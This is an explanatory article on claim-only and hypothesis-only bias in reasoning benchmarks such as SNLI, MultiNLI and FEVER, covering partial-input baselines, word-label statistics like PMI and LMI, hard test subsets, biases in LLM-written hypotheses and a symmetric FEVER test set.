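# Claim-only and question-only bias in reasoning benchmarks

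## Tasks that need evidence, and models that never see it

Claim-only and question-only bias are weaknesses in benchmarks that test whether a language model can reason from evidence. Each item pairs a claim or question with evidence, such as a sentence, passage or image, that should determine the answer. In many of these benchmarks, a model given only the claim or question still scores far above chance.

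Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in their talk on *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, use the example claim "Trevor Griffiths was born on April 4, 1935". The evidence sentence gives the same date and describes Griffiths as an English dramatist. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, labels the claim correctly without seeing that sentence. This is odd, because the claim would read equally well with any other date, and a person who had never heard of Griffiths could only guess. Across FEVER, the fact-checking dataset that the talk is about, BERT labels 61.7% of claims correctly from the claim alone, compared with 33.3% for giving every claim the same label.

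### The three tasks

In natural language inference, a model receives a premise, which is the evidence, and a hypothesis, which is the claim. It has to decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the best-known dataset of this kind, SNLI, with about 570,000 sentence pairs. Crowd workers saw the caption of a photograph and wrote three new sentences, one for each label. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of entailment, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as neutral and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a contradiction.

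Fact verification is similar, except that the system usually has to find the evidence itself. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) contains 185,445 claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia sentences and then altered. Other annotators labelled each claim as supported, refuted or "not enough info". For example, the sentence "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island" refutes the claim "Fiji's largest island is Kauai". Annotators had to judge strictly from the selected sentences. If a sentence described Shakira as a Colombian singer, the claim "Shakira is Canadian" had to be labelled "not enough info", because a person can hold two citizenships.

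Evidence-based question answering replaces the claim with a question. Suppose a passage reports that a bridge opened in 1932 after eight years of work, and the question is when it opened. The answer is "1932", and a reader without the passage cannot work it out. In SQuAD, a set of more than 100,000 questions on Wikipedia articles by Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), the answer is a stretch of text from the passage. In other datasets the model picks from a list of candidates, fills a gap in a sentence or writes the answer freely. A list of candidates gives the model more text that it might use to guess the answer.

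### The partial-input test

Researchers train or prompt a partial-input model with one part of the input removed, while a full-input model receives everything. Partial-input models include claim-only, hypothesis-only, question-only and choices-only models. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes a typical hypothesis-only model. A pretrained encoder processes the hypothesis without the premise, an output layer turns the result into probabilities for the three labels, and training raises the probability of the correct label. For question answering, Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, kept each model's design intact and filled in the missing part with noise. They either assigned the questions at random or replaced the passage with gibberish that still contained the candidate answers.

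Strictly speaking, such a model has an impossible job. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) describes the prediction of an inference label from a single sentence as "ill-defined". Success at it is therefore informative, and the reason is easy to state. Let C be the claim, E the evidence and Y the label. The majority baseline is the accuracy of always giving the most common label:

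M = max over y of P(Y = y)

A claim-only model is a function g(C) that never receives E. The best possible one picks the likeliest label for each claim, and its accuracy is

A = Σ over c of P(C = c) × max over y of P(Y = y | C = c)

A can never be lower than M, because g can output the most common label for every claim. If C and Y are independent, the most likely label is the same for every claim, so A equals M. A gap between A and M therefore means that the claim alone carries information about the label.

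A toy dataset shows how little it takes. Suppose there are 300 pairs, 100 for each label, and some of the claims contain a negation such as "not" or "nobody":

| | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation in the claim | 60 | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| No negation | 40 | 90 | 90 | 220 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |

A rule that answers "contradiction" when there is a negation and "entailment" otherwise gets 60 pairs right in the upper row and 90 in the next, for a total of 150 out of 300, or 50%. That is 17 points above the majority baseline of 33%, and the rule uses no evidence. It never gets a neutral pair right, but no other rule that looks only at negation can score higher overall.

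Could so small a sample produce the pattern by chance? Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, give a test for this. They start from the assumption that in a real test of language understanding no single word should predict the label, so with three balanced labels a word should go with each of them a third of the time. Their statistic is

z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where p is the observed share, p₀ the expected one and n the number of occurrences. Here p is 60/80, p₀ is 1/3 and n is 80, which gives a z of about 7.9. Even after the correction Gardner and colleagues apply for testing 28,000 different words at once, the threshold is only about 5.

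The accuracy gap can fail to reveal bias, though, when one label dominates. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a hypothesis-only model on ten datasets. On ADD-1, which has two labels, it scored 85.27%, the same as the majority baseline. The hypotheses could still be informative, because a word could cut the probability of the common label from 85% to 60% without changing the best guess.

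Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, avoid this by measuring information in bits instead of accuracy. They train one model with the input and one without it, and compare how much probability each puts on the right label. In the toy data, knowing whether there is a negation provides about 0.2 of the 1.58 bits needed to distinguish three equally likely labels. For BERT on SNLI, the hypothesis alone provides 0.55 to 0.59 bits on average, depending on the label, compared with 1.06 to 1.31 for the premise and hypothesis together. The premise alone provides practically none. This fits how the dataset was built, since workers wrote one hypothesis per label for every premise, so the premise alone cannot favour any label.

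A more practical limit is that researchers test the particular g they trained, not the best possible one. If it fails to beat the baseline, a stronger model might still succeed. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) also uses planted code words to show that a dataset can contain regularities no partial-input model can find, because they reveal the label only when both halves of the input are present. Failure to beat the baseline is therefore only weak evidence that a dataset is clean, although success is good evidence of a problem.

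### Where the success comes from

A claim-only model can beat guesswork for at least three different reasons, and they call for different remedies.

One is the wording of the claims. An artefact is a feature that the way people made a dataset left in it, and that predicts the label without being a reason for it. The term goes back to *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018). In that paper, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues traced such patterns to the habits of crowd workers. They add that an artefact does not make any single example wrong. Each of the 60 negated contradictions in the toy data may be a valid contradiction, and the problem is that negation is more common among contradictions than among examples with other labels.

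Gardner and colleagues model how the proportions become skewed. In the two-label case, a writer who sees a word paired with the "wrong" label discards the example with probability r and draws another. The word then appears with the favoured label in 1/(2 − r) of cases, or two-thirds when r is one half. Collecting more data from the same writers doesn't change this share, but it makes the skew easier to detect and, presumably, to learn.

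Artefacts can lie in grammar as well as in word choice. In FN+, one of the datasets that Poliak and colleagues tested, the builders made hypotheses by swapping a word in the premise. Some swaps worked, such as changing "That is the way the system works" to "That is the way the framework works", but others produced ungrammatical sentences such as "That is the way the system creations", which was labelled "not entailed". Broken grammar therefore became a sign of that label. When Poliak and colleagues checked samples by hand, 88% of the hypotheses that their model had correctly labelled "entailed" were grammatical, against 20% of those it had correctly labelled "not entailed". The model's accuracy was 61.1%, against a majority baseline of 57.5%, and this small gain did not come from inference.

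Another dataset in the same study, SPR, contains hypotheses that anyone can label from world knowledge without seeing the context, such as that some experts were sentient, or that a campaign was. The hypothesis-only model reached 86.6%, compared with 65.4% for the majority baseline and 80.6% for the best published system that also had the premise. Poliak and colleagues hesitate to call this an error. I think they are right, up to a point, because a model needs to know that dogs are animals to connect a caption about dogs with a sentence about animals.

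A task doesn't test whether a model uses the evidence if the model can answer from prior knowledge. Some earlier work on textual entailment, which Poliak and colleagues cite, excluded hypotheses like "Paris is the capital of France" because they are true whatever the premise.

Uneven label frequencies are the simplest source of bias. In FEVER's training data, 80,035 of 145,449 claims (55%) are labelled "supported", so a model can learn to favour that answer without reading the claim. Thorne and colleagues gave the development and test sets equal numbers of each label, which removes the advantage there. The imbalance can be harder to spot in other benchmarks. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examines benchmarks in which a model reads the record of an AI agent's failed attempt at a task and names the step that caused the failure. In τ-bench, a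 test of customer-service agents, replaying the attempt could confirm such a step for only 11.1% of failures. Where few failures have a real decisive step, the labelled step is almost always where the agent gave up, so the rule "always answer the last step" is almost always right. Counting how often each step number is the answer could miss this pattern, because attempts differ in length and the last step's number varies.

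The Griffiths claim fits all three explanations. FEVER's claims come from Wikipedia, as does part of BERT's training text, so the model may have been trained on text containing the date. It may also have learned that plain affirmative sentences tend to be supported, or that most claims are. One correct answer cannot show which explanation is right, so researchers have to change the data or the model to find out. The CNN question-answering dataset, for example, replaces all names with placeholders so that a model cannot draw on what it had learned about a person. For FEVER, Schuster and colleagues compared models with and without pretrained word knowledge and concluded that wording was the main cause.

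### Why it matters for a benchmark score

A shortcut is a decision rule that uses an artefact in place of the intended reasoning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the layout changed, because it had learned the positions instead of the shapes. An ordinary test set could not have exposed this, since it shares the layout of the training data. Reasoning benchmarks usually draw their test items from the same source as their training items, so they have the same problem.

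A partial-input model shows that a shortcut is available, but it doesn't measure reliance, the degree to which a given full-input model's answers depend on that shortcut. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) similarly distinguishes between a cue that exists and a cue that models use. An available shortcut still changes how a score should be read. A full-input model with 80% on the toy dataset is 47 points above the majority baseline but only 30 above a rule about negation. Kaushik and Lipton make a similar complaint that, without partial-input results, nobody can tell whether a new model design is better at matching questions to passages or only at classifying passages.

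In fact-checking, the correct label can change while the claim stays the same. Schuster and colleagues give the example of the claim that the tennis player Simona Halep "failed to ever win a Wimbledon title", which was true until she won one in July 2019. A system that reads her updated Wikipedia page should change its answer, but a claim-only model gives the same label before and after the win because its input is the same.

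## SNLI and MultiNLI: labels predicted from the hypothesis alone

The roughly 2,500 workers who wrote SNLI's hypotheses knew the label before they wrote each sentence. They saw only the photo captions, not the photos. According to Bowman and colleagues, the workers kept their sentences about as short as they could while still allowing a clear judgement, at around seven words, while the captions averaged 14.

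Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, repeated the procedure on more varied text. Their dataset, MultiNLI, has 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten genres, including fiction, telephone calls, travel guides and government reports. Only five genres appear in the training data. The "matched" test set comes from those five and the "mismatched" set from the other five.

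### What each instruction leaves behind

The simplest way to write a sentence that must be true is to leave out details from the caption. For a caption about a woman who is selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock, one SNLI worker wrote "There are at least three people on a loading dock". A sentence that might be true needs a detail that the caption neither confirms nor rules out, so the worker added a motive, writing that the woman is selling the sticks "to help provide for her family". For the false sentence, the worker denied part of the scene and wrote that the woman is "not taking money for any of her sticks".

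Gururangan and colleagues found the same patterns across the dataset. Entailed hypotheses tend to use general words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", and they replace exact numbers with "some" or "at least". Neutral ones add adjectives ("tall", "sad"), superlatives ("first", "favorite") and reasons or purposes. Contradictions contain "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing". Some of these patterns may come from the instructions, whose sample answers included "animals", "outdoors" and the purpose "to catch a stick".

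"Sleeping" is also a strong sign of contradiction because of how Bowman and colleagues defined the task. They wanted both sentences to describe the same scene, because otherwise a hypothesis about a man could refer to a different man and would contradict almost nothing. Under this convention, "The man is sleeping" contradicts any caption in which a man is doing something else, so a worker paid to write false sentences can reuse it for many captions.

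The length of a hypothesis also helps predict its label. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis has 9 words or punctuation marks, while 60% of entailed hypotheses have 7 or fewer. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that workers often wrote entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, every word also occurs in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

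In *Natural Language Inference*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, Potts counts the link between negation and contradiction as an artefact. He accepts that the link has a linguistic motive, since negation is the natural way to contradict someone. He still calls it an artefact because one could build a dataset in which negation went with the other labels, and people would have no trouble with it. For example, "The shop is closed" entails "The shop is not open", and a model that treats "not" as a sign of contradiction would get this wrong.

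### Classifiers without the premise

According to Potts, Leonid Keselman first observed in a 2016 course project that hypothesis-only models do well on SNLI. Three groups published the finding independently in 2018. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a sentence as a collection of words and adjacent word pairs. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test set correctly from the hypotheses alone, against a majority baseline of 34.3%. On MultiNLI it reached 53.9% on the matched set and 52.3% on the mismatched set, where the baselines were about 35%. Two other classifiers gave similar results.

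These figures include lucky guesses. As a rough model, suppose the hypothesis's wording reveals the label for a share k of the examples and the classifier guesses at random among the three labels for the rest. Its accuracy is then k + (1 − k)/3. By this estimate, the wording reveals the label for perhaps half of SNLI (67% accuracy) and 31% of MultiNLI (53.9% accuracy).

To find the words responsible, Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

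PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

This is the same as the logarithm of p(label | word) / p(label). For example, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025) reports word counts from a third of SNLI's training data. "Nobody" occurs 592 times, 93% of them in contradictions. Each label has a prior of one third, so the ratio is 0.93/0.333, or 2.79, and its natural logarithm is 1.03. "Motion" occurs only 32 times, but 97% of these are in entailed hypotheses, which gives a slightly higher PMI of 1.07.

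A ranking by raw PMI would therefore put a word that hardly matters above one that matters more. Gururangan and colleagues corrected for this by adding 100 to the counts. If every word-label count grows by 100, the contradiction share for "Nobody" becomes (551 + 100)/(592 + 300), or 73%, and its PMI falls to 0.78. For "motion" the entailment share drops to 131/332, and the PMI to 0.17. (Local mutual information, which researchers later applied to FEVER, deals with rare words by multiplying by frequency instead.)

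Even "Nobody" occurs less than once per 200 hypotheses, so no single word can explain an accuracy of 67%. The classifier has to combine many weak signs. Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, used a Naive Bayes model, which is about the simplest method that does this. For each label, the model multiplies the label's overall frequency by the probability of each word in the hypothesis given that label, then picks the label with the largest product. It ignores word order but still scored 63.3% on SNLI.

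In 2015, one of Bowman and colleagues' baseline classifiers had a feature for every word and word pair in the hypothesis, along with features that compared the hypothesis with the premise. It scored 78.2%, but they didn't report how well the hypothesis features did by themselves.

### The hard subset

A model trained on the same data with full inputs could be using the same cues. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into an easy subset, which fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and a hard subset containing the rest. They then trained three of the strongest inference models of the time (DAM, ESIM and DIIN) on full premise-hypothesis pairs and scored them on both subsets.

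| Accuracy (%) | SNLI, all | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MultiNLI matched, all | MultiNLI matched, easy | MultiNLI matched, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 | 72.0 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| ESIM | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| DIIN | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

All three models score more than 20 points lower on the hard part than on the easy part. On SNLI, about two-thirds of DIIN's errors are in the hard third of the test set. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on artefacts and that the field had overestimated its progress.

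The second conclusion seems safe, but the size of the drop is a poor measure of reliance. FastText scores zero on the hard subset because the subset contains only pairs it got wrong. DIIN scores 72.7% there, so it must be getting a lot from the premise. The hard subset may also contain more examples with doubtful labels. When Bowman and colleagues had four more workers label each test pair, the majority overruled the writer's label in 6.8% of cases. The hypotheses in these pairs are still worded to fit the writer's label, so a hypothesis-only model will tend to miss the official label, which puts the pair in the hard subset. Models could do badly on these pairs simply because people disagree about them.

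Tsuchiya's experiment tests more directly whether models rely on the hypothesis. He made his own easy and hard parts with the Naive Bayes model and found a similar drop in accuracy. Two neural networks scored 87.8% and 90.1% on the easy part, but 57.8% and 65.6% on the hard part. He then replaced every word of the premises with a symbol for "unknown word" and tested the trained networks again. They still labelled 66.0% and 56.7% of the easy part correctly, but only about a third of the hard part. The networks had been trained with premises throughout, so they had evidently learned to use the hypothesis by itself. But their training had included no blank premises, and their behaviour without a premise doesn't show how much they rely on the hypothesis when a normal premise is present.

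Gururangan and colleagues warn against training only on hard examples, because filtering out the easy ones creates new artefacts. If one removes every contradiction that contains "no", the remaining examples with "no" are mostly neutral or entailed, and the word becomes a sign of those labels. The filter also removes sound inferences, such as the step from "dog" to "animal". They would rather balance the artefacts across the labels. The hard subset has stayed in use longer as a test set. *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference* (2021), for instance, uses it to evaluate debiased training.

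### Sentences written to order, and sentences labelled afterwards

Poliak and colleagues asked whether hypothesis-only bias depends on how a dataset is made, and sorted their ten datasets into three groups. In "elicited" datasets, people wrote a hypothesis for a given label. In "judged" datasets, the pairs came from automatic procedures or existing text, and people only supplied labels. "Recast" datasets were converted automatically from data for other language tasks. The hypothesis-only model was a neural sentence encoder with a classifier on top.

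| Dataset | Group | Pairs (approx.) | Majority baseline (%) | Hypothesis-only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | recast | 3,400 | 49.95 | 49.95 |
| ADD-1 | judged | 5,000 | 85.27 | 85.27 |
| SICK | judged | 10,000 | 56.87 | 56.87 |
| MPE | judged | 10,000 | 42.40 | 42.40 |
| SciTail | judged | 25,000 | 60.04 | 66.56 |
| JOCI | judged | 30,000 | 57.26 | 62.61 |
| FN+ | recast | 150,000 | 57.48 | 61.11 |
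| SPR | recast | 150,000 | 65.44 | 86.57 |
| MultiNLI (matched development set) | elicited | 425,000 | 35.45 | 55.52 |
| SNLI | elicited | 550,000 | 34.28 | 69.00 |

The model beat the majority baseline on six datasets and matched it exactly on four. It gained 35 and 20 points on the two elicited datasets. Of the other datasets, only SPR comes close to these gains, and the model could often judge SPR hypotheses from world knowledge.

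A plausible reason for the difference is that SNLI workers chose their words with the label in mind, so the label could shape the wording. For MPE, which also uses photo captions, the builders simplified a caption of either the same photo or a different one, and people then judged how it related to four other captions, so nobody was trying to write a false sentence. The word counts fit this explanation. In SNLI, "sleeping" goes with contradiction in 88% of its occurrences. In MPE, the most frequent of the contradiction words that Poliak and colleagues list is "sitting", which goes with contradiction in only 51%. Tsuchiya offers the same explanation for the contrast between SNLI and SICK, whose sentences were made by applying hand-written rules to existing descriptions.

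Poliak and colleagues are more cautious and see no general trend by method of construction. The four datasets on which the model failed are also the four smallest in the table, which is another reason for caution. With a few thousand examples, a classifier may have too little data to learn which words go with which label. SICK looks like an example of this. Tsuchiya's Naive Bayes model answered "neutral" for nearly every SICK hypothesis and never answered "contradiction", yet Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work by Lai and Hockenmaier that found negation highly predictive of SICK's labels. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) compared several ways of collecting hypotheses and found that hypothesis-only models did little better than chance on average, but it notes that its training sets were too small for these figures to be very informative.

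DPR is doubtful for a different reason. Its hypotheses repeat the whole premise with a pronoun replaced by a noun, so "People raise dogs because they are obedient" becomes "People raise dogs because dogs are obedient". A well-informed reader doesn't need the premise. The 2018 model was at chance because it didn't know enough about dogs and thieves to reject "People raise dogs because dogs are afraid of thieves", which a current language model presumably would reject.

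Full-input models can also do poorly on a dataset with a low hypothesis-only score. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), people wrote hypotheses intended to fool a trained model, in three rounds of increasing difficulty. RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, scored 51.0%, 42.6% and 41.5% on the three rounds when trained on this data without premises, and 71.3%, 43.3% and 43.0% with them. In the last two rounds, the premises raised the score by at most 1.5 points, even though the hypotheses revealed much less about the label than SNLI's do.

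### Hypotheses written by language models

Researchers now often have language models, rather than crowd workers, write the hypotheses. Proebsting and Poliak tested whether this removes the artefacts. They gave GPT-4, Llama-2 70b and Mistral 7b nearly the same instructions, word for word, that SNLI's workers had received, and had each model write hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training captions. This produced 133,629 training pairs per model. They also tried PaLM 2 but dropped it after agreeing with only 77% of its labels in a sample of 300 pairs.

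They then trained two hypothesis-only classifiers on each dataset, a Naive Bayes model on single words and a version of BERT. Naive Bayes scored 64% on SNLI, 80% on Mistral's hypotheses, 85% on Llama-2's and 92% on GPT-4's. The BERT results, which an earlier version of the study, *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), gives in full, were higher in every case:

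| BERT trained on hypotheses from | Tested on SNLI (%) | Llama-2 (%) | Mistral (%) | GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 72 | 70 | 65 | 88 |
| Llama-2 | 58 | 91 | 70 | 81 |
| Mistral | 51 | 77 | 86 | 72 |
| GPT-4 | 65 | 73 | 68 | 96 |

The machine-written data is much more biased than the original. A classifier that receives GPT-4's sentences without the premises gets only one label in 25 wrong. Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels in their sample, slightly more than for SNLI (92.7%), so the bias doesn't come from GPT-4 misunderstanding the task, and checking whether the labels are correct would not have revealed it.

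The main cause seems to be repetition. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, over a fifth of the total. Mistral used "sitting on a bench" about as often. When Mistral had to write something that might be true, it often used "may" or "could", and 98% of the occurrences of these words are in neutral hypotheses. SNLI's sample answer for entailment begins with "There", and 99% of the word's 16,707 occurrences in Mistral's data are in entailed hypotheses. With only the ten most informative words as features, Naive Bayes exceeded 60% accuracy on each of the generated datasets but barely beat the majority baseline on SNLI. SNLI's 2,500 crowdworkers had the same kinds of habit, but spread over many more words.

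The table also shows that the cues carry over from one writer to another. Every classifier trained on one language model's sentences does far better than chance on those of the other two. Oddly, the classifier trained on SNLI scores 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses but only 72% on SNLI's own. GPT-4 probably uses the same tricks as the crowd workers, but more consistently. For example, Gururangan and colleagues had listed "outdoors" as a sign of entailment in SNLI, and 97% of its 8,182 occurrences in GPT-4's data are in hypotheses labelled entailment. Memorisation of SNLI is a less likely explanation, because GPT-4's hypotheses share few words with the human ones for the same captions, and a manual review of thousands of examples found no sign of paraphrase.

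Proebsting and Poliak acknowledge limits to the experiment. They used a single prompt and, unlike most builders of generated datasets, didn't filter the output. The models also wrote for each caption without seeing their earlier sentences, while SNLI's workers could consult a help page with instructions not to reuse a sentence. All three models date from 2023, and newer ones may vary their wording more. But the bias comes largely from the task, since any writer who starts from a label can fall into the habit of using similar wording for it.

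Some dataset builders now publish a hypothesis-only check, but its results are easy to misread. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports that two versions of Google's Gemma model score between 21% and 29% without the premise, below the 33.3% of random guessing, and concludes that the data is robust against simple artefacts. But the scores are F1 values, which combine precision and recall, so they can't be compared directly with chance accuracy. If the F1 is an average over three equally common labels, a model that always answers "neutral" gets 16.7%. Scores in the twenties could therefore come from a model that mostly answers "neutral", which is a sensible answer when the premise is missing. In that case, the scores would not show whether a classifier trained on SEA-NLI's hypotheses could learn to predict the labels.

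## FEVER: claims labelled without their evidence

Unlike SNLI's workers, the people who wrote FEVER's claims did not start from a label. Labelling was a separate task, done by annotators who did not see the Wikipedia sentence a claim came from. The wording of a claim can still be used to help predict its label, because of how the writers produced false claims.

### How true claims became false ones

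Thorne and colleagues took sentences from the introductions of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages. Annotators turned each sentence into simple true claims and then altered those claims in up to six ways. The guidelines illustrate the alterations with the claim "Barack Obama toured the UK":

| Alteration | Example |
|---|---|
| Rephrase | President Obama visited some places in the United Kingdom. |
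| Negate | Obama has never been to the UK before. |
| Substitute something similar | Barack Obama visited France. |
| Substitute something dissimilar | Obama attended the White House Correspondents' Dinner. |
| Make more specific | Obama made a state visit to London. |
| Make more general | Obama visited a country in the EU. |

If the original claim is true, only its negation has to be false. Obama may have visited France as well as the UK, so a page about the UK tour doesn't refute the claim about France. Under the labelling rules, a list of someone's films or jobs did not refute a claim that the person had another one, but a stated birthplace did refute a claim about a different birthplace, since a person has only one. A substituted claim could therefore easily be labelled "not enough info", while a negated true claim would usually be labelled "refuted". This meant a claim's wording could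 predict its label, even though nobody had chosen the words with a label in mind.

In trials, Thorne and colleagues found that most annotators had trouble negating a claim without just adding "not", so the final interface highlighted alterations that contained the word, to discourage its use. Annotators may have switched to other stock phrases, such as "failed to" and "refused to", which predict the label about as well as "not" does.

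### Accuracy without the evidence

Schuster and colleagues trained claim-only models on FEVER and compared them with systems that use evidence. They used the development set because the labels of the official test set were hidden.

| Model | Input | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | none | 33.3 |
| DA, the original FEVER baseline | claim and evidence | 52.1 |
| InferSent, random word vectors | claim | 54.1 |
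| InferSent, GloVe word vectors | claim | 57.3 |
| BERT | claim | 61.7 |
| NSMN, the leading FEVER system | claim and evidence | 69.7 |

BERT beats the original baseline by almost 10 points and is 8 points behind the leading system, without reading a word of evidence.

The 8-point gap understates how useful evidence is. The 52.1% for DA matches the score Thorne and colleagues reported for a full pipeline, which has to search Wikipedia for the evidence and often fails to find it. The same kind of model reached 80.8% when given the right sentences. The NSMN score presumably includes retrieval errors too. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, Thorne and Vlachos (2020) avoided retrieval errors by supplying the evidence directly. RoBERTa scored 61.5% on claims alone and 88.9% with evidence.

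Part of that 27-point gain may come from a different shortcut. Claims labelled "not enough info" have no evidence of their own, so Thorne and Vlachos paired them with random sentences from the closest Wikipedia page. A model could learn that a sentence with little connection to the claim means "not enough info". When they discarded this label, the claim-only score rose to 79.1% and the full-input score to 92.2%, narrowing the gap to 13 points. Guessing between two equally common labels gives 50%, so the claim alone accounts for about two-thirds of the full-input model's improvement over guessing.

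The claim-only models might be relying on memorized facts rather than on phrases in the claims. Because BERT was trained on Wikipedia, Schuster and colleagues tested this with InferSent, an older sentence encoder whose word vectors are supplied separately. They compared GloVe vectors, which are learned from large text collections and carry some information about the world, such as which names and places occur in similar contexts, with random vectors, which carry none. Replacing GloVe with random vectors lowered the score by only 3.2 points, so they conjecture that world knowledge is not the main reason for the models' success.

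This is good evidence that wording can account for most of BERT's lead over the baseline. The model with random vectors is 20.8 points above the baseline, which is 73% of BERT's lead. It could not have learned the subjects' biographies from the training claims either, since Thorne and colleagues kept all the claims written from one Wikipedia page in the same part of the dataset. But the experiment does not measure how much BERT has memorised. GloVe stores associations between words, while BERT may have memorised whole statements. BERT's 4.4-point lead over InferSent with GloVe could come from memorised statements or from being better at picking up patterns in wording.

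### Finding the give-away phrases

To find the phrases responsible, one could rank them by p(l | w), the share of a phrase w's occurrences that have label l. As with raw PMI on SNLI, rare phrases would then come out on top, so Schuster and colleagues used local mutual information (LMI) instead:

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) × log [ p(l | w) / p(l) ]

The logarithm is the PMI. The factor p(w, l) is the share of all phrase occurrences in the dataset that are phrase w with label l. This factor makes a phrase's score depend on how many claims the phrase can affect.

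As an example, suppose a dataset contains 10,000 bigrams (pairs of neighbouring words), of which 2,000 are in refuted claims, so p(l) is 0.2:

| Bigram | Occurrences | In refuted claims | Share refuted | LMI for "refuted" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "did not" | 100 | 83 | 0.83 | 0.0118 |
| a rare bigram | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.0003 |
| "was a" | 500 | 110 | 0.22 | 0.0010 |

For "did not", the calculation is 0.0083 × ln(0.83/0.2) = 0.0118. The rare bigram has the highest share but the lowest LMI, because it helps with only two cases. "Was a" is five times as common as "did not" but gives almost no information about the label.

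In FEVER itself, the ten bigrams with the highest LMI for "refuted" are these:

| Bigram | LMI in training data (millionths) | Share refuted, training | Share refuted, development |
|---|---|---|---|
| did not | 1,478 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| yet to | 721 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| does not | 680 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| refused to | 638 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| failed to | 613 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| only ever | 526 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
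| incapable being | 511 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| to be | 438 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| unable to | 369 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| not have | 352 | 0.78 | 0.92 |

Nearly all of these phrases express negation. ("Incapable being" is presumably "incapable of being" without its "of".) "To be" has a share of only 0.50, but it makes the list because it is common and because half is still well above the 20% of training claims that are refuted. The shares tend to be higher in the development set, but some increase is expected because a third of the claims there are refuted.

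The phrases associated with "supported" are weaker predictors. "Least one", from "at least one", has that label in 90% of its occurrences in the training set and 77% in the development set. A vague claim such as "there has been at least one windstorm in Stanley Park" is unlikely to be false. The phrases associated with "not enough info" include the names Wyatt Earp, Will Ferrell and Tim Rice, none of which occurs in the development claims. Keeping each page in one part of the dataset stops a model from benefiting from such names, but not from an annotator's habit of writing "failed to" whatever the page.

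These phrases appear in only part of the dataset. Schuster and colleagues found that 34.3% of refuted development claims contain at least one of the 1,000 strongest bigrams for "refuted". The corresponding figures are 32.8% for supported claims and 16.2% for "not enough info". BERT must therefore also use weaker cues, longer patterns or memorized facts to reach 61.7% accuracy.

### Building the symmetric test set

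To test how far full-input models rely on the claim, Schuster and colleagues built a test set in which the claim is useless by itself. They started from an existing pair and wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence, which describe a contrary state of affairs. Combining each claim with each piece of evidence gives four pairs. In one of their examples, the original claim is that a man called Stanley Williams never left Cuba:

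| Claim | Original evidence: Williams was in a street gang with roots in South Central Los Angeles | New evidence: Williams was born in Havana and did not leave the country until he died |
|---|---|---|
| Original: "Stanley Williams stayed in Cuba his whole life." | refuted | supported |
| New: "Stanley Williams moved from Cuba to California when he was 15 years old." | supported | refuted |

Each claim now occurs once with each label, and so does each piece of evidence. For every phrase in a claim or its evidence, p(l | w) is therefore exactly 0.5. A model can do better than chance over the four pairs only by comparing the claim with the evidence. World knowledge still helps with some pairs, such as knowing that Los Angeles is not in Cuba. Schuster and colleagues left out the "not enough info" label because pairs with that label are easy to make.

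Schuster and colleagues applied the procedure to 239 original pairs, 99 supported and 140 refuted, which gave 956 pairs in total. They picked the originals at random from those that NSMN had labelled correctly. Two people then labelled a sample of 285 pairs and agreed with the intended label in 94% of cases. The reported Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.88. With two equally common labels, chance agreement is about 50%, and (0.94 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) is 0.88.

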